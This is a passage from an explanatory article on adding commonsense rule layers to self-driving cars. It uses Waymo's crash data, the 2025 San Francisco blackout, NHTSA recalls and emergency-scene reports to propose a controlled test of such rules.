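Even rare false obstacles can cause a crash. Suppose two cars ahead change lane to prepare for a turn, and the system applies a rule that wrongly infers an obstacle in the lane. The car brakes from 50 kilometres an hour at 6 metres per second squared. A driver 12 metres behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard. About two seconds after the false alarm, the car behind hits the first one while travelling 32 kilometres an hour faster. The driver behind was too close, but the crash would not have happened without the false obstacle. If the false alarm lasted about 20 frames, the detector could still be more than 99.9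 per cent accurate over an hour of driving.

### When small errors accumulate

Open-loop tests also miss errors that build up over time, because each new sample puts the car back where the human driver was. Suppose a planner heads 1 degree too far left at 50 kilometres an hour. After three seconds it is 0.7 metres from the human's path, which is an unremarkable error, and the next sample starts from the correct position. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from wherever the planner has taken it. If the planner doesn't correct itself, the car is 2.4 metres off course after ten seconds and probably in the next lane.

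Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. If the human driver went around a parked van and the planner chose to wait, the planner gets a large error for a safe decision.

In the published results, a low open-loop error doesn't always come with good closed-loop driving. Wei and AbdAlmageed's system had an average error of under half a metre on recordings but failed nearly four in five CARLA routes. The open-loop test used real streets and the closed-loop test simulated ones, which may explain part of the gap. Writing out reasons lowered the open-loop error of Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1. In simulation, the car also left the road less often, but the distance it drove between events that were its fault barely changed. Two systems are too few to establish how well open-loop scores predict driving in general, but they show that a lower error can't replace a driving test.

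### From CARLA to the street

A good result in CARLA might not carry over to real roads. Kimbrell and colleagues trained their traffic-light network on answers from a CARLA function that reports the state of the light affecting a given vehicle. For real roads, people would have to provide those answers. One of the printed rules also depends on knowing which vehicle is first in line at a traffic light, which a real car would have to work out from its cameras and map. CARLA's drivers also obey traffic laws, which real drivers don't always do.

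Parr and colleagues' results on real scenes suggest that the inference itself works outside the simulator. But their method was different, so their results can't be used to estimate how well the Dallas results would carry over to real scenes.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis are the only driverless cars with enough miles for a comparison of crash rates. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where Waymo drives most.

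| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any airbag opened | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Based on the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The gap is too large to be luck, and the way Waymo estimated the human benchmark can't easily explain it. The company raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without that adjustment Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower. Waymo did not adjust the serious-injury or airbag figures, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

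An outside study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The institute also criticised the federal system used to monitor automated vehicles. According to Carrier Management (2026), the study covered 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

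Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Even 271 million miles therefore provide little evidence about the worst crashes. The human benchmark also includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful driver. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data wouldn't list such a car as involved. For example, if a robotaxi blocks a lane and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, Waymo doesn't count the crash.

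None of this isolates the effect of written rules, because it compares a whole service, including its maps and remote staff, with human drivers. It does set a high standard for any added layer. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the reduction compared with human drivers is smaller for these, at 48 per cent, than for the other main types. A layer that made the car brake needlessly would add to these collisions, though the figures don't separate out those in which Waymo's car was in front.

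### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions.

The cars already had a sensible rule for dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., with no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

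Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, some of them for other reasons, such as congestion. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the area. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, because *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages from Waymo's data.

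According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

Junction by junction, the cars did quite well, since they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The damage came from the rule about asking for help, which worked for one car at one broken signal but failed when hundreds of cars met dark signals on the same evening. In ASP, an exception for power cuts might look like this:

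```
ask(S)      :- dark(S), unsure(S), not outage(S).
four_way(S) :- dark(S), not ask(S), not officer(S).
```

By default, the program concludes that a car should request help when it can't interpret a signal. If somebody adds the fact that the power is out, the program withdraws that conclusion and the car takes its turn, unless a police officer is directing traffic. Waymo's fix follows similar logic, though its code may differ. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests for help. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests.

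The rules are short, but they depend on facts that are hard for a car to get. A single car can't easily tell a citywide power cut from one broken signal, so `outage` has to come from the electricity company or from many cars' reports. The car also has to recognise a dark signal and work out who arrived first. Police were directing traffic at some junctions that evening, and a car whose detector missed the officer might drive into traffic the officer had just waved through. The Dallas rules, as published, could have made matters worse, because they infer a red light from crossing traffic.

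### Flares, cones and floodwater

In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars about how the cars behave around emergency crews. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already made about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars, including cars that obstructed fire-station entrances (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023).

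The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes Waymo as the obvious target. Waymo declined to comment, and the regulator had not opened a safety investigation into the issue at the time.

Rules could help by combining weak clues. A cone alone means little, and so does smoke, but a driver who sees both slows down. A program can do the same:

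```
scene(A) :- area(A), #count { C : cue(A,C) } >= 2.
```

Here `cue(A,C)` means the car has detected clue C, such as a flare or a flashing light, in area A. Two different clues are enough to identify a scene, so the car could recognise one even if its detector missed the fire engine. It would still need a detector for each kind of clue. Roadworks with cones and flashing lights would also count as a scene, which is acceptable if the car responds by slowing down and keeping out.

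Developers generally program self-driving cars to stop when uncertain, as Fortune (2025) notes in its report on the power cut. Stopping is a poor default in front of a fire station or in the only open lane, where the car could block an ambulance. A better rule would make the car stop where it leaves room for others. To follow that rule, the car would need to detect which way a fire engine is heading and have data on how wide it is.

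Waymo's recall notices contain more detail than the letter about what went wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter motorway construction zones at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

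A written rule could address either fault. If the fault was in recognition, a rule could state what a driver already understands, that a row of cones is a barrier despite its gaps, provided that the detector reports enough of the cones. If the fault was in the priorities, a ranked list like the one for the parked van would at least let an engineer find the line that ranked the closed lane too low. Waymo's software update improves recognition, changes the priorities and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. It also improves the car's response to emergency vehicles there.

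The strongest support for a simple rule comes from a recall in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it possibly couldn't cross, and slow down without stopping. Since the car could detect the water, a rule to stop before deep water might have been enough. But the car would also need to judge the depth, because stopping on a fast road for every large puddle would recreate the problem of false obstacles.

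Waymo's problems with school buses suggest that a clear rule is not enough to make a car drive correctly. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and few traffic rules are easier to write down. Waymo's engineers surely knew this law, but the company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their behaviour around school buses. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Most of the reported incidents happened after the software fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is still investigating the probable cause of the incidents in Austin.

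### A test that could settle it

After the power cut, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). NHTSA, the US regulator, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles. Such standards would show whether a car drives well enough, but researchers would have to compare the same car with and without commonsense rules to find out whether the rules improve its driving.

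Crash counts on public roads can't show whether a layer of commonsense rules prevents the worst crashes. At Waymo's present rate of serious-injury crashes, a test of a layer that halved them would need about four billion miles with the rules and another four billion without them to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a clear difference. Researchers would have to stage the rare situations that lead to such crashes instead.

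People who didn't write the rules should choose those scenes and finalize the list before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the programmers could add a rule for each scene, and the test wouldn't show whether the system can handle scenes they didn't anticipate. The test should also pair each dangerous scene with a harmless one that looks similar, so that a car can't pass just by stopping for everything.

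| Dangerous scene | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|
| A dark signal during a power cut | A green signal in strong glare |
| A cyclist hidden behind a van | A cyclist who turned off behind the van |
| Drivers swerving around an animal | Drivers changing lane before a turn |
| Cones closing the lane ahead | Cones beside an open lane |
| Deep floodwater | A shallow puddle |

A test should run three versions of the car through every scene, all with the same sensors, planner and other software. The first has no extra layer, the second adds the rules, and the third adds ordinary code that receives the same information as the rules, remembers lost objects for a few seconds and slows the car when the detector is unsure. Suchan and colleagues' tracking test and the Dallas group's animal test both lacked the third version.

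The test should start in a closed-loop simulation with realistic sensor errors, then move to a private track with dummies. If the car without the rules fails in 10 per cent of the dangerous scenes and the rules halve that rate, each version needs about 435 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would record every outcome, including near misses, illegal moves and unfinished trips.

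Researchers should count false alarms separately in ordinary traffic, where hazards are so rare that false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose hidden obstacles appear once every 10,000 miles and the rules catch 90 per cent of them, but also produce a false alarm every 500 miles. The car would then stop needlessly about 22 times for each obstacle the rules caught. To measure this safely, a company could run the layer in cars already on the road without letting it control the brakes, and log each time it would have used them. The researchers should decide beforehand how many needless stops they will accept.

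The rules make the car drive better if it beats both of the others on scenes its programmers had never seen and stays within the limit on needless stops. If it beats only the plain car, a few lines of cautious code would work as well. Researchers can run the simulated part of the test without a car company, since Kimbrell and colleagues have released their code and CARLA is an open platform.
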